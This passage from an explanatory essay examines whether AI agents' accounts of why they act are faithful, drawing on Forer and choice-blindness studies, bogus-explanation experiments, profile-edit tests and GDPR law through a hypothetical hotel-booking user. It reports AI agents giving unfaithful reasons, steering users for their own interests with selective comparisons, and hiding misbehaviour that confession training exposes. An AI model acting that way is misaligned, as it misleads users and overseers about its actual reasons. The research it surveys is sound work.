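Most of the statements were true of most of the students. For example, 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. The sketch was therefore fairly accurate and highly plausible, but it was an unfaithful account of what the questionnaire had revealed, because nobody's answers had influenced it. The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake online test; 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing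 to use it in their future work.

Ruth's "yes" is evidence only to the extent that she would be less likely to say it about someone else's profile. Suppose she accepts 90% of the lines that an agent writes from her own history and 80% of those it writes from a stranger's, since most hotel guests like comfort and fair prices. If a line is equally likely to come from either history, her "yes" raises the probability that it came from hers to only

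0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

If the lines were so specific that she accepted only 20% of the stranger's, the same answer would raise it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

*Science versus the stars* (2008) tested whether 52 students could pick out their own personality summary when shown it alongside a bogus one. They did so more often than chance when their summary came from a standard personality questionnaire, but not when a computer had generated it from their astrological birth chart. Their accuracy ratings showed Forer's effect for both kinds of summary. People can therefore recognise a description that contains real information about them if they have another to compare it with, but Ruth sees only one on a profile page.

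Judging each statement separately also helps. Sixteen of Forer's students gave the sketch the top rating of 5, although only two had accepted every statement in it. Forer concluded that overall verdicts mislead more than verdicts on specific statements. Asking people later whether an account convinced them is no substitute for asking at the time. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, half of the students who had given the sketch a 5 remembered giving it a lower rating.

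### Reasons for choices that people never made

Forer's students accepted vague statements that were mostly true. People can also accept as their own a preference that contradicts one they have just expressed, and then give reasons for it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) called this choice blindness in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

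Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of cases, and in at most 26% when everything they said afterwards was counted. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones.

Raters who didn't know which explanations had followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations named a feature that only the substituted face had, which couldn't have been the reason for the original choice. A few named a feature that only the originally chosen face had, such as praising a woman's smile when the substituted face looked solemn. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer such errors from group averages, whereas a swap can expose them in one person's explanation.

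The effect also occurs with products other than faces. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to choose between two jams and between two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so the researchers could swap the samples by turning the jars over. Customers noticed about 14% of the swaps at once, and about a third when the count included later reports and remarks that the second taste was somehow stronger or sweeter. Having something at stake did not make them more alert. Half of the customers knew that they would get their chosen product as a gift, but they noticed no more of the jam swaps than the others did, and fewer of the tea swaps (20% compared with 46%).

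*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on political opinions that comes closest to a profile page. Before the 2010 Swedish election, an experimenter asked voters how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues such as fuel tax and unemployment benefit. For 113 voters, the experimenter secretly covered the answers with a different set that favoured the opposing side. When these voters had to justify some of the altered answers, they corrected only 22% of those answers. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which side each voter favoured, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions moved towards that camp by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among voters whose answers had not been altered.

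Accepting a false record does not always change what people want. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment before an election in Argentina, as reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants detected 40% of the altered answers in person and 45% online. None of the 56 people interviewed in person switched candidates, and online the altered answers had no significant effect on voting intentions. People were also less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they didn't ask to change the altered ones. In *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, a study of investments and pensions, 62% of the responses from people who missed a swap still reflected their original preferences, while 20% implied a significant change.

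Suppose Ruth's agent tells her, "You said you prefer to be close to the venue, even if the hotel is noisy," when she had said the opposite. These experiments suggest that she may well accept this and add that she likes to arrive fresh for the first talk. She would then be endorsing a preference and a reason that were never hers. Her reply would also enter the conversation history, where the agent could later quote it as evidence. A company reviewing the exchange would see a user confirming her profile in her own words.

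### Noticing without objecting

These detection rates may underestimate what people notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of their choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked at all the pairs again and picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. For the first swap, the figures were 24% and 76%.

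The later test doesn't prove that people noticed the swaps when they happened, because they could have remembered both the photograph they chose and the one they had to explain, and spotted the mismatch only after hearing about the trick. But participants' pupils widened more at swapped photographs than at unswapped ones, even when they didn't mention the swap. This suggests that they detected some part of the mismatch, though not that they did so consciously. The swaps were easier to catch than in the original study, because there were more of them and participants looked at each photograph for five seconds before explaining.

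Ten people never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had assumed the swap was part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Others did not mention some swaps because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error.

Ruth's silence is poor evidence that her profile is accurate, whether she fails to notice an error or notices it and says nothing. The difference matters to a designer because, if users notice errors but assume that they misremember or that there is a reason for what the app wrote, asking "Did you really say this?" could bring out objections they would otherwise not raise.

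### Explanations with nothing behind them

Other experiments have tested how people respond when an AI's explanation of its output is unrelated to how the output was produced. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, called these bogus explanations. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest, then showed them predictions from a fake AI and let them change their answers. The researchers fixed the accuracy of the predictions at 50%. Half of the participants also read explanations by ChatGPT, which had to justify each prediction using a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

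The two measures of trust gave opposite results. People who read the explanations reported more trust in the AI than the others did (a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but fewer of them ever switched to the AI's answer (7 of 40 compared with 10 of 40). Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the difference in switching was only three people. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions, so they may have had less reason to switch. The result is a reason not to measure trust with a questionnaire alone, but it does not establish that bogus explanations make people more cautious.

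More informatively, the participants missed a sign that some explanations were unfaithful. These explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Nobody pointed out the discrepancy, and most of those who commented found the explanations plausible. Ruth's agent might likewise cite friendly staff as a reason for picking the Alba when it had never seen a review.

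*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger effects on behaviour. Fifty people saw maps with several routes and the travel time for each. After they chose a route, an AI agent recommended one that served the agent's own interests and was typically longer, as an agent might do if a shop owner were paying for passing traffic. Eighty-eight percent of participants changed their route at least once.

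Two styles of explanation changed people's minds more than 43% of the time. One was a long, truthful discussion of things like traffic signals that gave no reason for choosing the recommended route. The other compared the recommended route only with slower ones. Flattery changed people's minds 18% of the time, and statistics 15%. An agent that gave no explanation and listed the routes by speed in a table still changed their minds 10.7% of the time. The table also made the better route easier to see, so the missing explanation may account for only part of the drop. Participants did not have to drive the routes, and might resist more if they did.

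The two successful styles didn't need false statements. Ruth's agent could compare the Alba with a more expensive hotel across town and never mention the Miramar, and everything it said would be accurate. The travel times on the maps show that people can be misled even when they can see the relevant facts.

Users may also not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict which students would drop out of university. In one task they hid an instruction in the AI's explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But across all the tasks, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. Users may therefore check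 a flattering profile least, and if Ruth is happy with a booking, she will probably skim the reasons for it.

Reading more explanation did not reliably help people judge whether the AI was right. The written explanations in this study were genuine, in that they reflected how the AI had weighed each student's data. When the AI disagreed with them, readers with no previous experience of AI gave up a wrong answer 77% of the time and a right one 73% of the time. Readers with experience did better, giving up a wrong answer 51% of the time and a right one 37% of the time.

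### Inferences from people's own chats

A personal profile should be easier to judge than a song or a student's record, because the user is the expert on it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues tested this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026). They built a tool that draws inferences about a person from their exported chats and links each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 inferences. The tool chose about half of them for being sensitive, and participants picked the rest.

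Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were mostly curious rather than upset. One compared the experience to reading a journal and said it brought out patterns they had not been aware of. This is a reason to treat the ratings with caution, because someone who accepts a new claim about themselves isn't simply checking it against what they already know. No participants rated inferences from a stranger's chats for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 77% is due to the Forer effect, people's tendency to accept generic descriptions as accurate about themselves.

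Participants did catch specific mistakes. The tool had taken a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, given one person the wrong name, and described a single request as a habit. One participant objected, "I only asked you one time." A classifier would struggle to find such errors, because only the user knows why she typed something. Similarly, Ruth could explain that her card was declined because it had expired.

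Participants could be uncomfortable with an inference even when it was accurate. Fourteen of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true ones, and let inferences from a passing task expire. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 3.75 with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations and 2.58 with advertisers using it. It averaged 2.34 with outside tools acting on it, though about half of the participants found such tools hard to picture.

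The links to source messages helped participants decide what to correct. But the inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may never have made or used them. Even in a real product, such a link would show Ruth where a belief came from, but not what the agent did because of it.

### What a user can check

Ruth can confirm that she likes to walk, but she is equally likely to say so whether this preference decided the booking or had no effect on it. In the earlier calculation, an even chance that the account is faithful would therefore stay at 50%. If developers also train the agent on such answers, it may learn only which accounts she approves of.

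She learns more from a "no", but it is ambiguous. If the agent says that she is short of money and she isn't, the agent may be giving a reason it didn't act on, or it may be faithfully reporting a mistaken belief. She should correct the agent in either case, but the correction would address the cause of the booking only in the second.

To avoid vague sketches, Forer advised asking for varied predictions that distinguish one person from another. An agent could therefore replace "you value comfort" with "you would pay 45 euros more for a quiet room, but not if it added 20 minutes to your walk." Many travellers would reject that description, so Ruth's agreement would be evidence that it is accurate, but not that it reports what the agent believed about her.

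To learn what caused the agent's choice, Ruth needs predictions about the agent, such as "if the Miramar had cost 150 euros, I would have booked it." She can't check this against what she knows about herself, but later bookings can contradict it. Forer also warned that opposite assumptions can lead to the same prediction. If the nearest hotel on Ruth's next trip is also the cheapest, booking it fits both "you like to walk" and "you are short of money". Only trips where the nearest hotel is expensive will show her which one the agent acts on.

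## Tests of designs meant to make the account faithful

Ruth could learn more from her next few bookings if she knew that the agent could use only the profile she can read. Some researchers have tried to build recommenders with this restriction. Others don't restrict the agent's information, and instead try to improve its reports or check them against its behaviour.

### A profile that is the only information about the user

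*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed splitting a recommender into two parts. The first turns a person's ratings, reviews and past behaviour into a short description in ordinary language, which the person can read and rewrite. The second chooses items using that description and nothing else about the person. The description has to be short because people will only correct a profile they can easily check.

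The restriction on the second part makes the profile binding. If Ruth's agent sees only the words on her profile page, the belief that she is short of money can't affect a booking unless it is on the page or the agent infers it from what is there. A company could no longer show her a cleaned-up profile while the agent used a fuller one. An auditor could also check the restriction from outside. If two people with very different histories have identical profiles and make the same request, the agent should book the same hotels for both, apart from random variation.

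Even a binding profile doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of a particular booking. If Ruth's page has twelve lines, the agent can still name the wrong one as its reason. The model's own preferences, such as those about price that Kireyev measured, wouldn't appear on the page, because they aren't facts about Ruth.

The restriction is also hard to keep. Radlinski and colleagues concede that a short profile can't list every film a person has seen, so a recommender may need some side information to avoid repeats. A travel agent might similarly need a list of past bookings, which also reveals what Ruth usually pays. Radlinski and colleagues point out that an earlier system, built by some of the same researchers, showed people a text summary, but its algorithm relied on numerical weights that the summary left out. A personal agent has many more sources of information outside the profile,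 including old chats, emails and the wording of the request itself.

The agent may also read more into the profile than Ruth does. "Star Wars" can mean one film, a series or a whole fictional universe, and people disagree about what counts as funny. Language models also add inferences, as when Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes classed users as Asian after a chat about food. If a profile says that Ruth books early, walks everywhere and brings her own lunch, a model might treat her as short of money, even though the profile contains no statement about money that she could delete. If developers train the two parts together, the recommender may also learn to interpret some phrases differently from how Ruth does.

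### The edit test

To find out whether a profile is binding in practice, a researcher can change it and see what happens:

1. Choose a fixed set of requests and record what the agent books for each over repeated runs.
2. Change one statement in the profile, for example from "enjoys walking" to "prefers quiet hotels".
3. Before running anything, write down which bookings should change and which should stay the same.
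4. Rerun the requests with everything else unchanged.
5. Restore the original profile, make an irrelevant edit of about the same length, such as adding that Ruth likes jazz, and rerun the requests again.

The result to report is

selective effect = (change after the relevant edit) − (change after the irrelevant edit)

Suppose the agent books quiet hotels on 30% of runs with the original profile, 55% after the relevant edit and 38% after the line about jazz. The increases are 25 and 8 percentage points, so the selective effect is 17 points. Without the fifth step, the researcher would report 25 points, although about a third of that seems to come from changing the text at all. The third step matters because almost any change in bookings can look sensible afterwards.

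Passing the test shows that the agent acts on the statement, but not that the page is complete. The agent could move Ruth to quieter hotels and still pick the cheapest quiet one because of a note she can't see, so every line of a sanitized profile might pass. Blanking the page is a useful companion test. If the agent's bookings for Ruth still differ from its bookings for a stranger with a blank page, information about her is reaching it by another route.

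### Edits to film and hotel profiles

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a recommender of the kind that Radlinski and colleagues had proposed. A language model summarised each user's film or hotel reviews in a profile of at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small older model, to predict the user's rating of an item from the profile and the item's title. On films, its predictions were almost as accurate as those of a standard method that represents each user as a list of numbers people can't interpret. Its typical error was 0.94 stars on a five-star scale, compared with 0.93 for the standard method.

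For the edit test, they picked 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference about a feature such as comedy, and had a language model rewrite each profile to say the user liked it. They then ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature. The share of top-ten items with the feature rose for every feature tested, although they show the size of each increase only in a chart.

Rewriting profiles in the opposite direction, so that users disliked something they had previously liked, had much less effect and only slightly lowered the share of matching items. The average rating in the data was 4 out of 5, so few profiles mentioned any dislikes and the model had little chance to learn what dislikes imply. In a product trained on similar data, Ruth might be able to change her recommendations by writing "likes quiet hotels" but not by writing "dislikes noisy hotels".

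Ramos and colleagues did not test an irrelevant edit for comparison. They also had to let the rewritten profiles be longer than the originals to change the recommendations, so the edited text differed in more than the one preference.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) retrained the model, roughly matched its published accuracy, and then tested edits to the user profile more strictly. They began with a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies. One edit added a liking for action scenes and fast-paced thrillers, and a stronger one replaced the whole profile with a taste for crime and mystery. The model rated 110 items from each of three genres, and in this test it also saw a description of each item.

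| Items | Change in predicted rating after adding action | Change after switching to crime |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.186 | +0.059 |
| Action | +0.195 | +0.066 |
| Crime | +0.204 | +0.086 |

Both edits raised the ratings of all three genres, and the differences between genres were small enough to be due to chance. After the switch to crime, the share of crime items in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. A user who completely rewrote the description of her tastes would have seen almost the same list, with slightly higher scores.

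The reason becomes clear when the predicted rating is split into parts:

predicted rating = overall average + profile effect + item effect + interaction

The profile effect adds the same amount to every item, so it can't change the order one person sees them in. Only the interaction, which depends on the combination of profile and item, can move crime films up the list for someone who likes them. In a grid of 25 real profiles and 24 items, the profile effect accounted for 48.5% of the variation in ratings and the interaction for 16.1%. When the model saw only titles, as in the original study, the interaction accounted for 4.1%. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that editing the profile lets users control how generous the model assumes they are, but not what it recommends.

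They trace the problem to the training data rather than to the idea of a readable profile. Every example was an item the user had chosen and reviewed, so the model never saw a mismatch between a person and an item. It could predict ratings fairly well just by learning that some people are generous and some films are widely liked. In a separate test, each method ranked one item a user had liked among 99 the user had never tried. A method trained for ranking placed the liked item at the 81st percentile on average. The profile model placed it between the 51st and 54th, and guessing would give the 50th.

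The researchers also tried steering the model's activations from romance towards crime. A probe's estimate of the probability that the user preferred crime rose from 6% to 100%, but the average rating of crime items fell by 0.015. A dashboard of probe readings would have shown the user that her correction had taken full effect, even though her recommendations would have stayed the same.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Mamie and van den Bergh tested three short profiles they had written themselves, while Ramos and colleagues rewrote 200 profiles based on real reviews. But an interaction this small makes a large effect in the original test unlikely. Although this recommender had no other information about its users, its profiles still did not work as a reader would expect. Making the profile the only input keeps out hidden facts, but the model also has to learn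 to use what the profile contains.

### Edits on Instagram

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook in which Meta took almost the opposite approach. The recommender keeps all its usual information about users, but it also shows them a list of interests inferred from their activity. Users can add new interests or suppress existing ones. Meta has added machinery to make these edits take effect, including separate storage so that later inferences can't overwrite them.

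On the day people added new interests, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6% of them. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so the researchers randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with parts of the machinery switched off. Switching everything off reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points:

| Part of the machinery | Loss when removed |
|---|---|
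| Searching for videos that match the new interest | 13.7 points |
| Reserving places near the top of the feed | 11.1 points |
| Raising matching videos in the ranking | 8.7 points |

The split depends partly on the order in which the researchers removed the parts. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that a little under half of the new interests would have brought a matching video without any of these parts, although the two figures use slightly different definitions. Without a comparison group, all the matches would have appeared to result from the edit.

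In another randomized experiment on suppressing interests, all users had Meta's existing filter, and some also had a system that demoted videos similar to the ones they had rejected. Adding this system reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so they don't measure how often a rejected topic still came back.

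This is the best evidence that editing a profile can change what a live product does, because it comes from real users and random assignment. But one matching video a day is a weak standard. For 82.6% of users with a declared interest, matching content made up at least 5% of their recommendations, which leaves plenty of room for influences that their profiles don't mention. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users see only a ranked part of the interest list and can't see the system's full internal state. If Ruth added "prefers quiet hotels" to a travel product built like this, a quiet hotel might appear in her results that afternoon while the product's belief that she is short of money still determined the other results.

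The experiments also provide little evidence about the inferred interests that users left alone, since most of the system's mechanisms serve interests users have just added. Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason (41% of rejections) was that they had watched such content without being interested in it. Such a rejected interest may still faithfully explain why similar videos kept appearing.

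### Training a model to name what changed its answer

Developers can also leave the agent's information alone and train it to report better. The difficulty is that nobody has a stock of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, produced approximate ones by experiment. For each word in a text that a model had classified, they calculated

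influence = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text with the word blanked out)

The researchers treated the most influential word as the correct explanation. They then trained two models on 50,000 such examples in one of three formats, in which the model named the word, blanked it out, or replaced it with one that should reverse the answer. To test a new explanation, they edited the text accordingly and checked whether the model's answer changed. The larger model, with 13 billion parameters, improved in all three formats when judging whether social-media posts were positive or negative.

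| Format of explanation | Answer changed, before training | Answer changed, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blanking out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replacing the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the model on correct classifications instead produced no such gains, so the improvement came from the explanations. But when the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the larger model's explanations got slightly worse in the second and third formats. Gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks mainly when the model only had to name a word.

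If the model names "early" as the decisive word and deleting it doesn't change the answer, the explanation fails this test, however sensible it sounds. Some good explanations fail too, because a post may contain several words that would each have been enough to produce the answer. Even the explanations the researchers constructed by measurement changed the larger model's answer only 30.4% of the time, so 25.5% is closer to the practical limit than it looks.

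Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model knows why it answered as it did, because anyone could guess that "hate" makes a post negative, and replacing it with "love" would reverse most classifiers' answers. Doi and colleagues did not check whether another model's explanations would do as well, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people. Plunkett and colleagues provide more convincing evidence on this point because they trained models on randomly chosen preferences, which an outsider could not have guessed.

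To adapt the method to Ruth's agent, a developer could delete each of her notes in turn, measure how much the probability of the booking changes, and train the agent to name the note with the largest effect. This could teach it to give "short of money" as the reason even when "likes to walk" sounds better, but it would work only for influences that exist as text a developer can delete.

### Tracing an action through the agent's history

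Another approach doesn't rely on the agent's explanation at all. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay an agent's history to a model one step at a time, where a step might be a user's message, a retrieved memory or the output of a tool. After each step they calculate how probable the agent's final action has become:

gain of step i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

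Within a step that produced a large gain, they score each sentence by adding two quantities:

drop = log p(action | history) − log p(action | history without the sentence)

hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | history)

The first is high if the action depends on the sentence, and the second is high if the sentence is nearly enough by itself to produce the action. Suppose Ruth's agent has a 60% probability of booking the Alba, given everything in its history.

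| Sentence in memory | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop + hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her card was declined" | 25% | 30% | 0.88 − 0.69 = 0.19 |
| "She likes to walk" | 55% | 15% | 0.09 − 1.39 = −1.30 |

The declined card gets the higher score. If the agent had told Ruth that it chose the hotel for the walk, the comparison would be evidence against its account, however persuasive that account was.

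In a similar example, the researchers told a financial assistant to be extremely frugal, but it recommended a $1,000 office chair. In an earlier message, the user had reported buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice and earning $800 with its help. The method scored that message highest in the history, and the sentence about the $800 highest within the message.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight scenarios that they had constructed, and compared its results with those of five people who marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed. In 94% of comparisons, the sentence that the method ranked highest was one that all five people had marked. The reported scores are consistent with a total of only 16 comparisons, so one more miss would have lowered the score by about six points. More importantly, the annotators judged which causes looked likely,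 so agreement with them measures plausibility. If an agent had picked a hotel because it came first in a list, a method that correctly identified this cause would probably have scored lower. A better test would use planted causes of known strength, including some that nobody would guess.

Like any deletion test, the drop score can miss redundant notes, and during the replay the earlier of two such notes gets most of the credit. The hold score only partly solves this. The method also can't find a belief stored only in the model's weights. Because the method needs the model's probabilities, Ruth would have to rely on the company to run it.

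### Checking the reasoning before acting

In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have an agent check its reasoning before it acts or saves anything to memory. The model writes four chains of reasoning in different styles and selects two of them. It searches these for faults such as unstated assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, and rewrites only the faulty steps. It then checks again, for up to ten rounds.

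On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 81% of the reasoning an 8-billion-parameter model produced this way had no detectable fault, compared with 25% for an ordinary chain of thought. Part of this gain results from the test's design, because the same checking procedure guides the repairs and scores the results.

Yuan and colleagues call such reasoning faithful when evidence supports each step, even if the steps did not produce the decision. A false account could therefore easily pass their check. Suppose an agent chose the Alba because it came first in the list. It could still say "Ruth likes to walk, the Alba is five minutes from the venue, so the Alba suits her", which contains no unsupported claim. If it gave its real reason, the check might well reject that as an unjustified inference, and the agent would then substitute a reason that the evidence supports.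 Unless the agent also changed the booking, the check would have replaced a faithful account with an unfaithful one.

The study didn't test for this, but one of its comparisons is consistent with the concern. Without the repair step, only 34% of the reasoning was free of faults, yet the model answered 44.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.7% when it made repairs. The repairs greatly improved the written reasoning without improving accuracy, though they may still have changed some individual answers.

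The check may be more useful earlier, before the agent saves the note. It is meant to catch unsupported inferences, such as concluding from one declined card that Ruth is short of money. Catching that mistake would give the agent a more accurate picture of her, however it later explained its reasons.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a confession, a separate report that a model writes after its answer, when asked, stating whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits can lower the reward for its original answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way. It often admitted to misbehaviour that its main answer had hidden, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

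Separating the two rewards removes one of the incentives behind the approval argument, because the model no longer has to defend its answer to score well. But someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest. A judge can do this when researchers have designed the task so that cheating leaves traces. Ruth's booking may leave no such trace, and the judge would then be no more able to assess honesty than the raters in the approval argument.

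A confession also covers broken rules rather than the causes of an agent's choices. An agent that books a cheap hotel because of a note in its memory has probably followed all its instructions, so it has nothing to confess. Developers could extend the method by planting notes whose effects they have measured and rewarding the agent for naming the ones that affected its choice. They would need to include cases where no note had any effect, because there were signs in Mehta's trials that models pressed to disclose hints may report ones that aren't there.

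### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data that a company processes about them. If the company makes a decision by automated means alone, and it has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can also demand an explanation with "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction.

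The CJEU held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, she has to be able to see how her data led to the result so that she can contest it. The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains, and closed proceedings are available when trade secrets prevent disclosure.

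The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. A language model could easily write a clear rationale, but if it did so after the decision, the text alone is no evidence of what the system applied. A company would need supporting evidence, such as reruns showing that the decision changes when the cited data change. With that evidence, the quoted wording doesn't seem to rule out a model-written explanation. However, the case concerned a credit score, and courts may treat language models differently.

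An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to be able to check the explanation herself. The expert's list of minimum information included the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these she could have tested whether the stated rule produced the agency's actual scores, which is close to comparing reported weights with revealed ones.

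Ruth's hotel booking is probably not significant enough to give her a right to this kind of explanation, though an automated refusal of credit or a job may be. She could still ask for her personal data. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers predictions about a person's economic situation, so a stored note that reads "short of money" should be part of what the company sends her. She would then know the note exists and could ask the company to rerun the Lisbon booking without it.
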